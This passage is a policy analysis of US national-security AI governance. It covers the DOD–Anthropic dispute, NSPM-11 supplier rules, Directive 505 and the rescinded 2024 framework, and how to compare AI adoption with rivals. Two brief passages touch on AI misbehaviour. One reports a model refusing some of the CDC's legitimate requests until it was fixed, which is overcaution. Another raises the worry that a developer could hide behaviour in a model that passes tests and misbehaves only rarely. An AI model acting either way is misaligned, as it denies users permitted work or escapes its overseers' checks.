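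### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for DOD let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some kinds of intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, DOD asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

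| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in DOD's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for DOD and others to phase it out |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
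| 5 March | DOD tells its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | A federal court in California blocks Trump's order and one designation |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
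| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told DOD that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also believed that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that DOD, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

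DOD's main concern was who decides how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Its leaders argued that the president and his appointees should decide, and that a supplier's terms of service should not restrict them further. Hegseth called Anthropic's worries "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told DOD in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Waiting for a company to answer the phone during a fast-moving operation could lead to deaths. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

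The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues in the government's favor that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology is an operational risk, even if it means no harm. This is a good argument for having several suppliers, but a weaker one for treating one company as a possible saboteur.

Both sides had reasonable positions on the contract itself. A company can refuse to sell its product for a use it thinks the product can't handle safely, and a customer can buy from someone else. The lawsuits were about whether the government could go further and declare the company a security risk.

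Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model, shut it down or see what DOD types into it. The government did not rebut this. In the California court it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral judgements into a model before delivering it. That worry is harder to dismiss, because a model might pass every test and misbehave only in rare situations. But it applies to every developer's models, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended on the government's distrust of the company.

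The two courts disagreed about whether DOD's distrust was justified, and they applied different laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. The California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. As evidence that officials did not fear sabotage, she cited an email in which Michael told Amodei, the day after the designation, "I think we are very close here." In Washington, the majority held that DOD had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The same court had been reluctant in April to manage how DOD obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

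Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote in November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

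### The effect on intelligence users

The two disputed limits barely affected most analysts, since Anthropic already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. DOD's response affected them much more, because its removal order of 5 March applied to all of the department's systems, including those of its nine intelligence organisations. They had until 1 September to comply. The California injunction interrupted the removal but did not require DOD to use Claude, and the designation that the Washington court left in place gave the department a separate legal basis for removing it. Huamani reported that the September ruling lets DOD continue the removal.

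The NSA reportedly used Mythos in April, even though its parent department, DOD, had just declared the supplier a danger to national security systems. Officials may have considered the model too useful for cyber defence to give up, or DOD may have allowed an exception.

The department's removal order did not cover the CIA, but Trump's instruction was addressed to "EVERY Federal Agency". The State Department, the Treasury and Homeland Security, which each have an intelligence office, moved quickly to cut off access or cancel work, largely on the basis of a social media post. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary from spring 2026, noted that the government had issued no formal government-wide instructions.

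Switching models takes a lot of work even when a substitute is available. Contractors had built Claude into products they sell to agencies, and trade associations told the California court that some members would have to re-engineer those products to keep their DOD contracts. An agency has to test the replacement on its own tasks, obtain new approvals and rewrite instructions that staff had tuned to the old model. Analysts may also have to learn where the new model tends to go wrong.

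### NSPM-11's rules on suppliers

The assurance rule in section 2(c) of NSPM-11 is meant to stop suppliers from disabling or altering a system, but it allows material changes that the government knows about and approves. Agencies can enforce the rule through contract clauses "or other means". An isolated network already provides much of this protection, because the supplier cannot reach the model. The rule matters more for services that a company runs on its own computers, where the company could switch off a customer's account in seconds.

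A supplier could refuse to sell its next model without breaking the rule, because it would not be disabling anything, but the agency would be left with an ageing model. The rule is also unclear about refusals that a developer trains into a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An intelligence analyst who asks about nerve agents could get similar refusals. Agencies can test for these before they accept a model. NSPM-11 does not repeat Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" clauses, so in principle an intelligence agency outside DOD could still accept a supplier's limits.

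Section 3(b) requires the Secretary of Defense, the DNI and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault and usually obliges the government to pay for work already done. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid it by selling through a firm like Palantir.

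Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the test as conduct inconsistent with "administration policy", but the memorandum's text is narrower and refers only to the policies in section 2. Those policies are still broad, and companies have no stated procedure for contesting a finding. The White House also did not define a "pattern", so a supplier cannot tell whether refusing the same clause in three negotiations would count. Section 3(b) is milder than what Hegseth announced in February, because it affects only government work. He told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

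Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year when they need an excluded company for national security. Acceptable reasons include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not say whether a waiver can be renewed. An agency that depends on an excluded company's model would be wise to start approving a replacement on the day it gets the waiver, because vetting alone could take more than a year if the new company has no clearance.

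## What rules govern AI used in intelligence work?

A different set of rules limits what officers may do with a model once it is running on a classified network. The Constitution and several statutes set the outer limits. Officers also follow instructions from the president and a directive that ODNI wrote for the whole IC. The presidential instructions are currently the least detailed of these rules, because Trump cancelled Biden's detailed rules along with NSM-25 in June 2026, and as of early December no replacement was publicly known.

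### Directive 505

Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. John Beieler, then the intelligence community's AI chief, had told The Washington Times (2024) that the coming rules were meant to last whoever was in charge. They have more or less done so thus far. Under Trump, ODNI made what it called technical amendments to reflect his orders against diversity programmes, but the amended text, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still requires agencies to look for unintended bias in their AI.

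The directive binds all 18 IC organisations, but it mostly leaves out free public tools that officers use on the same terms as anyone else, and models that an agency is only testing before a purchase. It also leaves out software from a parent department if nobody uses it for intelligence or hosts it on the IC's networks. For example, a chatbot that DOD gives NSA staff for booking travel would probably not be covered.

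Under the directive, the DNI appoints a Chief AI Officer for the IC, who is accountable for carrying it out. The head of each organisation also names a chief AI officer, and these officers form a council that the IC's Chief AI Officer chairs. ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer helps write any guidance that affects Americans' rights, and reports to the DNI on AI oversight at least once a year.

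Agencies must enter their models in a shared registry and audit them periodically. They must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless secrecy prevents it. Officers remain responsible for their conclusions and must be able to reject what a model suggests.

If a model might reveal classified material it was exposed to, its output takes the highest classification of everything it was exposed to. This could cause trouble in practice, because an agency that trained a model further on top-secret reports might have to mark even the model's summary of a newspaper article top secret. Officers may apply a lower marking if existing classification guidance supports it, but someone has to check that it does.

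Haines deferred several of the hardest questions, telling the IC's chief AI officer to write separate guidance on using AI to analyse data about Americans and a risk framework for the whole IC. The framework had to include at least the restrictions in NSM-25 and its companion document, both of which Trump has since rescinded.

### The assurance standard

An IC Standard is a more detailed document that ODNI issues under a directive. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued one in December 2024 on how analysts should cite open sources and commercial data, including services that use AI. The Action Plan recommended a standard on AI assurance under Directive 505 but did not list its contents.

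Congress has gone a long way towards listing them. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*, the DNI must set minimum rules for evaluating the IC's models. These have to cover:

- how agencies monitor a model's performance, and when they retrain or retire it;
- what performance they expect, and how a contract holds a supplier to it;
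- how auditors examine a model, and which documents they receive;
- when agencies test a model against deliberate attacks;
- which other systems could be affected when a model changes.

In December 2025 Congress added a requirement for testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and recognising objects in images. The IC's chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before buying them. The DNI's rules must, as far as possible, cover publicly available models that agencies host on classified networks, so an agency cannot skip evaluating a model because it is already widely used elsewhere.

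An assurance standard would be the obvious place to turn these rules into specific instructions. For a translation model, it would have to specify which languages and kinds of text to test, how many serious errors to allow, and how soon to retest after an update. Without these details, two agencies could both comply with the statute and still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

No public copy of the standard is known, more than 16 months after the plan came out. The Federation of American Scientists' catalogue of intelligence community directives lists three pieces of guidance under the directive on information sharing and none under Directive 505. This is weak evidence that the standard has not been issued, because ODNI may have issued it on a classified network or under another name.

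The statute set a deadline of 22 December 2024 for the evaluation rules, seven months before the Action Plan. Haines signed Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, 26 days after the deadline. The directive meets some of the requirements, such as regular audits, but delegates others. For instance, it makes the IC's chief data officer responsible for writing the standards for documenting synthetic training data.

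### The 2024 risk framework

The White House issued much more specific rules with NSM-25. They applied wherever AI was part of a national security system. The rules banned some of the riskiest uses and required extra precautions for the others, called "high-impact" uses. They also added separate protections for federal employees.

Three of the nine prohibitions are particularly relevant to intelligence. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as attending a protest. They could not infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone, which would rule out guessing a person's faith from a photograph of their face. They also could not distribute intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of this.

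These bans covered only uses with a forbidden "intent or purpose", and the word "solely" narrowed them considerably. For example, the first ban would not have applied to an agency that tracked a group of protesters partly because of a tip about violence.

A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, for example, safety, privacy or national security. Officials presumed that certain uses met this test, including classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when that could affect their freedom or job, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. An agency could therefore send out a report written entirely by AI only if the report carried a warning and the agency had first taken the precautions for high-impact uses. The CIA produced its first AI-generated report while these rules were in force, but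 it has not said whether it treated the report as high-impact.

From 22 April 2025, an agency had to take several steps before a high-impact use:

1. Write down the purpose, the expected benefits and the ways the system could fail, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.
2. Check the quality of the data, or get a description of it from the supplier.
3. Test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it.
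4. Train the operators in its limits, including the risk of relying on it too much.
5. Make particular people accountable for the decisions, and keep monitoring the system after it goes into use.

An agency was not supposed to use an AI system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks, but the agency made that judgment itself.

Each agency also had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board by 23 December 2024. The board included senior officials for technology, privacy, law, budgets and the agency's main mission. Every year the agency had to send the president's national security adviser an inventory of its high-impact AI uses.

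The chief AI officer could waive a precaution for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that the precaution would increase risk, seriously obstruct critical operations or gravely damage national security. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties or other relevant officials first and report the waiver to the national security adviser within three days. The DNI and the Secretary of Defense had to publish the number of waivers every year, which would have let outsiders track that number.

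An obvious weakness of the arrangement was that the same official was supposed to promote AI, chair the board that supervised it and decide on waivers. However, that official could waive the precautions but not the nine prohibitions. A Department of Homeland Security policy from October 2026 goes further and lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Two IC organisations belong to that department, but a general departmental policy may not cover their classified systems.

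The framework required agencies to update their whistleblower protections so that anyone using AI for intelligence could report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety. Agencies also had to have procedures for receiving complaints, anonymously where appropriate. The framework did not create a new legal right, so an employee who suffered retaliation would still have had to rely on existing whistleblower law.

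Rules like these also need people to apply them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit office, found that the DOD office responsible for trustworthy AI had problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that the office define roles in its forum for resolving these issues and how often the forum should meet. Half of the IC's organisations are in DOD, so a shortage of reviewers there could weaken safeguards that look thorough in a policy document.

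### What NSPM-11 put in its place

Trump replaced the framework with three assignments in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the formal title of NSPM-11.

| Section | Product | Due | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(c) | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | None found |
| 5(e) | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance on carrying it out | 3 October 2026 | None found |
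| 5(f) | Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October 2026 | None found |

The governance policy is the nearest equivalent to the old framework. It should be as consistent as appropriate with OMB memorandum M-25-21, the April 2025 rules for civilian AI. Those rules also have a high-impact category, with requirements for testing and human oversight, so much of the old structure could return. But there is no reason for civilian rules to cover unlabelled intelligence reports, so officials who copied them closely could restore the precautions without the bans written for spy agencies. The policy must also include reporting requirements, though NSPM-11 does not specify who should receive the reports or whether any would be public.

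The White House wants the joint strategy to set baseline security practices that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of important AI systems. That is a narrower purpose than the strategy's name suggests. The practices would help stop an intruder from stealing or altering a model, but they would not necessarily stop an agency from using a secure model to profile people by religion.

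Common test methods could fill part of the gap left by the missing assurance standard. If the NSA and the CIA measured translation errors in the same way, each could use the other's results instead of repeating the tests. But section 5(f) only requires officials to submit the methods to two White House advisers and publish them "where appropriate", so they could have met the deadline without the public learning anything. Keeping some tests secret is reasonable, since an adversary who knew the questions could prepare a model to pass them.

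It is unclear whether Directive 505 remains in force in the meantime. Trump rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance" along with the memorandum, and Haines wrote the directive partly to advance NSM-25's goals. But the directive probably survives, because ODNI issued it under statutes and an older executive order on intelligence, not under NSM-25. The nine prohibitions may still apply to intelligence agencies if the IC's chief AI officer had already copied them into the IC's own risk framework. If not, the directive refers to restrictions that no longer exist.

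NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their policies to match the new guidance, but only after officials issue it. A late governance policy would therefore also delay the revision of Directive 505.

On 21 November 2026, the *SI Ethics* page on the IC's website still listed the 2024 framework, with "AI" changed to "SI" in the title. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's new term for AI, which the State Department adopted in October for its emails, speeches and websites, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The listing could mean that ODNI still uses the framework, or that whoever changed the wording didn't check whether the framework still applied.

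### What a president cannot withdraw

The U.S. Code's section on AI in the IC, which neither a president nor a DNI can repeal, still requires every IC organisation to have a chief AI officer and the DNI to review the IC's AI policies every year. A separate provision from December 2025, set out in the notes to the same section, requires the head of each organisation to track how well its AI performs, including whether it is safe, fair and lawful.

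Some AI safeguards remain even though Trump rescinded NSM-25. But this statute lacks some of the strongest parts of the old framework: a list of prohibited uses, a yearly inventory of high-impact systems and a published count of waivers.

The statute also relies partly on documents that officials can change. The DNI's policies must be consistent with the IC's AI ethics principles. MeriTalk reported that the six principles ODNI released include respecting the law, being "objective and equitable" and keeping people at the centre of AI's development and use. But Congress allowed for "any successor guidance", so a DNI could replace the principles with weaker ones and still comply.

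The Constitution and surveillance law apply regardless of AI policy. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates much of the electronic surveillance that affects people in the United States and requires procedures that limit how agencies keep and share information about Americans. Executive Order 12333 has governed intelligence activities more generally since 1981, but a president can amend it.

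### An example: summaries of intercepted emails

Suppose the NSA lawfully intercepts a foreign trade official's emails, including some to an American economist in Ohio. Each night, a language model summarizes several hundred emails in one page for an analyst. This kind of tool is ordinary, and different rules apply to different parts of its work.

| Source | What it requires here | Who can change it |
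|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | The search must be reasonable | Only a constitutional amendment, though courts interpret it |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, where it applies | Limits on keeping and sharing the economist's information | Congress |
| AI provisions in the U.S. Code | Monitoring, audit rules and testing in proportion to risk | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General's guidelines under it | An approved purpose for collecting, keeping or sharing her information | The president and the Attorney General |
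| Directive 505 | Registration, audits, an impact assessment, a label on the summary and special guidance on Americans' data | The DNI |
| 2024 framework | Full precautions if the use is high-impact | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | Lawful use, with the agency's head accountable; the detailed policy is not public | The president |

The model might print the economist's name where a human writer would have put "a US person". Existing privacy rules are fairly well suited to this mistake because they cover the information whether a person or a model wrote the summary. According to DataGuidance's *USA*, ODNI's 2024 interim guidance on foundation models started from the same rules, noting that agencies may handle Americans' information for approved purposes under Executive Order 12333. Directive 505 also requires that the tool be designed, as far as feasible, to carry any restrictions on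 the emails over to its summary.

A summary can also misstate what someone wrote, which is harder to catch. Suppose the economist writes, "I can't send you the draft tariff list," and the summary states that she offered to send it. Surveillance law mainly governs who may collect and see her information, and does much less to ensure that a summary is accurate. Specific rules for AI are most useful for addressing this kind of error.

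Under the 2024 framework, the required precautions would have depended on how the NSA used the summary. If it was a principal basis for classifying her as a security threat, the agency would have had to test the tool in realistic conditions, train the analyst on how it fails and make someone accountable for the decision. If the analyst only used it to choose which emails to open, the precautions were probably optional. That distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. An analyst with 300 emails and an hour to review them may stop opening the originals, and the tool then becomes high-impact even though no one decided to use it that way.

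In June 2026, the published presidential rules stopped requiring a realistic test before the summary can count against her, though the NSA may require one internally. The NSA must still evaluate the tool, and under Directive 505 the analyst is still responsible for the conclusion.

If the NSA trains the tool further on the intercepts, deleting the economist's emails would not remove what the model had learned from them. The 2024 framework gave departments until 21 July 2025 to write procedures for several data problems, including models trained on information that turned out to be inaccurate or improperly obtained. NSPM-11 does not mention this problem, though the unpublished governance policy might.

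### The civil liberties dispute

The privacy group EPIC accused the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in NSPM-11. EPIC said the White House had told agencies to respect those rights but had given them little information on how to do it. EPIC also objected to the phrase "American citizens". That objection would matter in the example if the economist were a permanent resident.

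The administration points to the accountability principle in section 2(d) of NSPM-11, which keeps privacy law in place, bans unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. On this view, surveillance law already protects Americans, and additional AI rules mostly slow down the people who need the tools.

That answer has some merit. The 2024 framework gave nobody a right to sue, its bans had large gaps, and agencies judged their own compliance. Firing a named official over an unlawful search may be a better deterrent than requiring a form. In his assessment with Nguyen, Horowitz wrote that the memorandum's language on accountability would be a meaningful step if the administration took it seriously.

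Still, EPIC has the stronger argument on the practical question. A ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what is already illegal and gives an analyst no guidance on how to test a summary tool. Accountability also depends on someone discovering the mistake. The economist would probably never learn that a model had misread her email, so she could not complain, and the agency's head might not know either. Inventories, independent tests and waiver reports gave people inside government a way to find such errors without a complaint.

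Existing law may also be poorly suited to what AI makes possible. Reading every email an American exchanged with foreigners under surveillance once took more analysts than an agency could spare. A model can do it overnight, and each step might be lawful even if the result is a detailed profile of that person. Biden had ordered the Justice Department to write guidance on the constitutional questions raised by the IC's purchase and use of AI. NSPM-11 has no public counterpart to that order.

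Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, pointed out that the White House had forbidden unlawful domestic surveillance without settling whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. For classified work the executive branch usually decides first, and often nobody outside it knows there was a decision to challenge.

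## How can the United States compare its AI adoption with its rivals'?

One argument for loosening the rules on AI is that rivals are moving faster. In January 2026 Hegseth signed a DOD strategy for speeding up AI, which held that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. Whether that is right depends partly on how much foreign militaries and spy agencies use AI, and how well it works for them.

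The Action Plan recommends that DOD and the IC jointly compare AI adoption in the United States with that of its rivals. The White House calls these comparisons "AI net assessments" and justifies them in the plan by arguing that slow adoption by large organisations, more than any shortage of models, is the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. None of these assessments is public.

### Net assessment

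RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, defines net assessment as comparative analysis of the United States and its adversaries. An ordinary intelligence estimate covers only the foreign side. For example, ODNI's annual threat assessment of March 2026 described China as "the most capable competitor" in AI, but that phrase doesn't show whether Chinese officers use AI more than American officers do. Intelligence agencies mostly study foreigners, and DOD holds the records on its own forces, so there is a practical reason for them to produce a net assessment jointly.

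The practice is associated with the Office of Net Assessment, which the Pentagon set up in 1973 under Andrew Marshall, who ran it until 2015. A DOD directive quoted in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) told the director to compare the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities with those of other countries. For AI, standing would be how many people use it today, and trends would be how quickly that number is growing. Prospects are harder to judge, because they depend on things like chip supplies and whether commanders trust the tools. The directive also told the director to look for both threats and opportunities, and an opportunity could be a rival that had bought a lot of AI but couldn't get its officers to use it.

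Both sides of a comparison need interpreting, as a CIA estimate from the 1970s shows. Marshall thought the CIA was underestimating how heavily military spending weighed on the Soviet economy. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, to between 11 and 13 percent. It did so because it had concluded that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it used to think. The same weapons therefore cost more to make, and the higher spending figure was partly a sign of weakness.

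Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, wrote for CNAS (2025) that it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credited it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early. But Senator Chuck Grassley accused it of wasting money and asked to see the net assessments it had produced since 2007, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) called the office "sometimes opaque". It did most of its work in secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it was worth the money.

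Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment on 13 March 2025, four months before the White House published the AI Action Plan, which called for net assessments of AI. He reassigned the office's staff, ended its contracts and asked for a proposal to rebuild it within 30 days. In October 2025 he restored it with a lower status and a smaller budget. DOD's list of key officials still described the office as disestablished in August 2026, perhaps because its new head ranks too low to be listed or because nobody has updated the entry.

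It is not publicly known whether the restored office works on the AI comparison. The office would bring experience and some independence from the people who run DOD's AI programmes. But it traditionally looked 20 to 30 years ahead, whereas a count of AI users can be out of date in six months. The DIA knows more about foreign forces, and DOD's chief digital and AI office should know more about American use of AI. The White House did not name any of the three for the comparison.

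### What to measure

"Adoption" can mean at least six things, and a country can be ahead on one and behind on another.

| Measure | What it misses | Can outsiders observe it abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Waste, price differences and free models | Partly, though budgets rarely list AI separately |
| Contracts | Whether the product arrived, worked and found users | Partly, through public procurement notices |
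| Staff access | Whether anyone logs in | Seldom |
| Regular use | Whether the work matters | Hardly ever without secret sources |
| Automated tasks | Errors, and the time people spend fixing them | Occasionally, when a service describes a system in detail |
| Effect on missions | What would have happened without AI | Sometimes, in a war or where results are public |

Spending is a particularly poor measure of how widely an intelligence service uses language models. A service can download an open-weight model for free and run it on computers it already owns, so its AI budget might barely change while thousands of its officers start using the model. Contracts identify a product and a buyer, but a count of them includes products that have not reached operational use. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap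 "between prototype and trusted operational use".

Regular use is a better measure, but an officer who has a chatbot edit a weekly email counts the same as one who uses it to find a submarine. Counting automated tasks avoids that problem but can overstate how much work has been automated, for example when an agency automates translation and linguists then redo a third of it.

Commanders care about AI's effect on missions, which is the hardest aspect of AI adoption to measure. That effect can also change abruptly in a war. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI depends on a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut. An army that uses cloud-based AI heavily in peacetime might lose most of it in the first week of fighting, while one with fewer but self-contained tools might lose very little. In March 2026 the US Army announced ARIA, a project to build AI that works with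 poor communications, but it is still at an early stage.

The measures of AI adoption that are easiest to observe abroad are the least informative. American analysts can count a rival's published contracts, but they would probably need a source inside the organisation or access to its networks to learn how many of its officers used a model last week.

### An invented comparison

Suppose there are two security establishments, A and B. All the numbers here are made up.

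| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Share with access to AI | 80% | 40% |
| People with access | 80,000 | 24,000 |
| Share of those who use it weekly | 25% | 90% |
| Weekly users | 20,000 | 21,600 |
| Weekly users as a share of all staff | 20% | 36% |

More than three times as many people have access to the tool in A as in B. But B has slightly more weekly users despite its smaller staff, and its rate of use across the whole workforce is nearly twice A's. If A's leaders looked only at access, they would conclude that they were ahead in adoption.

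If AI saves each of A's weekly users three hours a week and each of B's one hour, A saves 60,000 hours a week and B saves 21,600, so A is well ahead again on benefit. A may have fewer users because the tool went mainly to people who needed it.

The table also suggests what each side should do next. If A gave the tool to its remaining 20,000 staff and they used it at the current rate, it would gain 5,000 weekly users. If it instead got half of the staff who already have access to use the tool weekly, it would gain 20,000. A should therefore spend its money on training and on connecting the tool to useful data, and buy few new licences. B's problem is too little access. Doubling access could double its weekly users to 43,200, although the staff who got the tool last would probably be less keen on it.

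This comparison assumes that A knows B's numbers. A can count its own users from its computer logs, but it has to estimate B's. A has more weekly users if B's true rate of weekly use is below about 83 percent. If an intelligence agency could only estimate that rate at between 50 and 90 percent, it would put B's total between 12,000 and 21,600 and could not say whether A or B was ahead. A single ranking would hide that uncertainty from the officials who read it.

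Rankings of civilian adoption have similar problems. According to The Cipher Brief, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 ranked the United States 24th in the world, with adoption of 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates. If those are shares of the population, the United States has about 95 million users, many times Singapore's entire population. The Cipher Brief said the ranking "maps uncomfortably" onto the Pentagon's own progress. That may be true, but a national survey doesn't show how soldiers or intelligence officers use AI at work.

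### Open evidence about China

Most public counts of foreign military AI cover China and rely mainly on procurement notices. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its unclassified tenders and contract awards. A notice typically lists the buyer and the item, and often the winning supplier.

The best-known study is *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. They searched more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, including autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence and software that predicts when machines will need repair. From these records they estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*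 (2025), examined 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. Established state-owned defence firms were still leading suppliers, but many of the winners were private companies and civilian universities.

The two studies' counts of Chinese military AI purchases, 343 and 2,857, can't be compared to measure growth, because the studies covered periods of different lengths and collected their records differently. Suppliers also had more reason by 2023 to describe ordinary software as intelligent. To measure a trend, somebody would have to run the same search on the same kinds of records every year.

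The notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants and who sells to it. A tender can also reveal a weakness, since an army usually advertises for something it doesn't have. But the notices are much weaker evidence of what the PLA uses. Counting them misses secret purchases and tools the military builds itself but includes products that went unused, and nobody outside China knows which error is larger.

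Counting contracts in the same way would have misled a Chinese analyst studying the Pentagon. In July 2025 DOD signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, which the analyst would have recorded as a major step in American adoption. Eight months later, DOD ordered its staff to remove the company's products.

There is less evidence about language models in Chinese intelligence work. *Artificial Eyes* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, found that Chinese military organisations had adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence tasks. The report relied largely on patents and procurement records and could not establish how widely the organisations used these models. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which found that DeepSeek's models had become part of the PLA's effort to modernise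 military healthcare. This is military adoption, but a hospital's use of a model is little evidence of whether commanders or intelligence officers rely on one.

The evidence on China's domestic security services is in some ways better. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined data on local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of political unrest. They found that officials bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Few studies have tried to measure an effect abroad, and this one was possible because protests happen in public. But it concerns cameras and policing, and outside researchers can't observe the results of most work by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency.

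A secret assessment could fill some of these gaps. Intercepted messages might show that officers distrust a new targeting tool, or a defector might describe a unit that bought one for an inspection and never used it. Such evidence is valuable but incomplete, and a few vivid reports from one unit can mislead analysts about an army of two million people.

### From comparison to changed programmes

The White House wants DOD and the IC to set up "an approach for continuous adaptation" of their AI programmes based on the comparisons. Somebody would have to work out why a gap exists, change a programme and measure again. The plan does not say who can order the change. DOD controls its own programmes, but the DNI has only limited power over the agencies' budgets, so if a comparison showed that the CIA should move money from licences to training, the decision would depend largely on the CIA's director.

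DOD's January strategy already commits the department to adopting AI as fast as it can, so it would learn little from a finding that it should hurry. A comparison with rivals could help it decide where to put the effort, for example into tools that keep working when the network fails, or into cleaning up data that models can't read.

A comparison can also lead a government to copy its rival. Soviet analysts in the 1970s could not see how the American space shuttle made economic sense and suspected a hidden military purpose, and Soviet leaders decided to build a similar craft. *Buran* flew once, without a crew, in 1988. An American agency that saw China putting AI into every command post might likewise conclude that the United States should do the same. But China could be doing it to make up for inexperienced staff officers, a problem the United States may not share. Analysts should have to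 explain what a rival's programme does for the rival before anyone proposes an American version.

Officials can overestimate US adoption by treating purchases as progress. If the comparison rewards agencies for access, they will buy licences, because that is the quickest way to raise the figure. An agency could report 100 percent access within a year while three-quarters of its staff ignore the tool. Agencies would be less likely to buy licences just to raise the figure if the assessments also tracked weekly use and results on a few real tasks, such as the time it takes to translate and check a set of documents.

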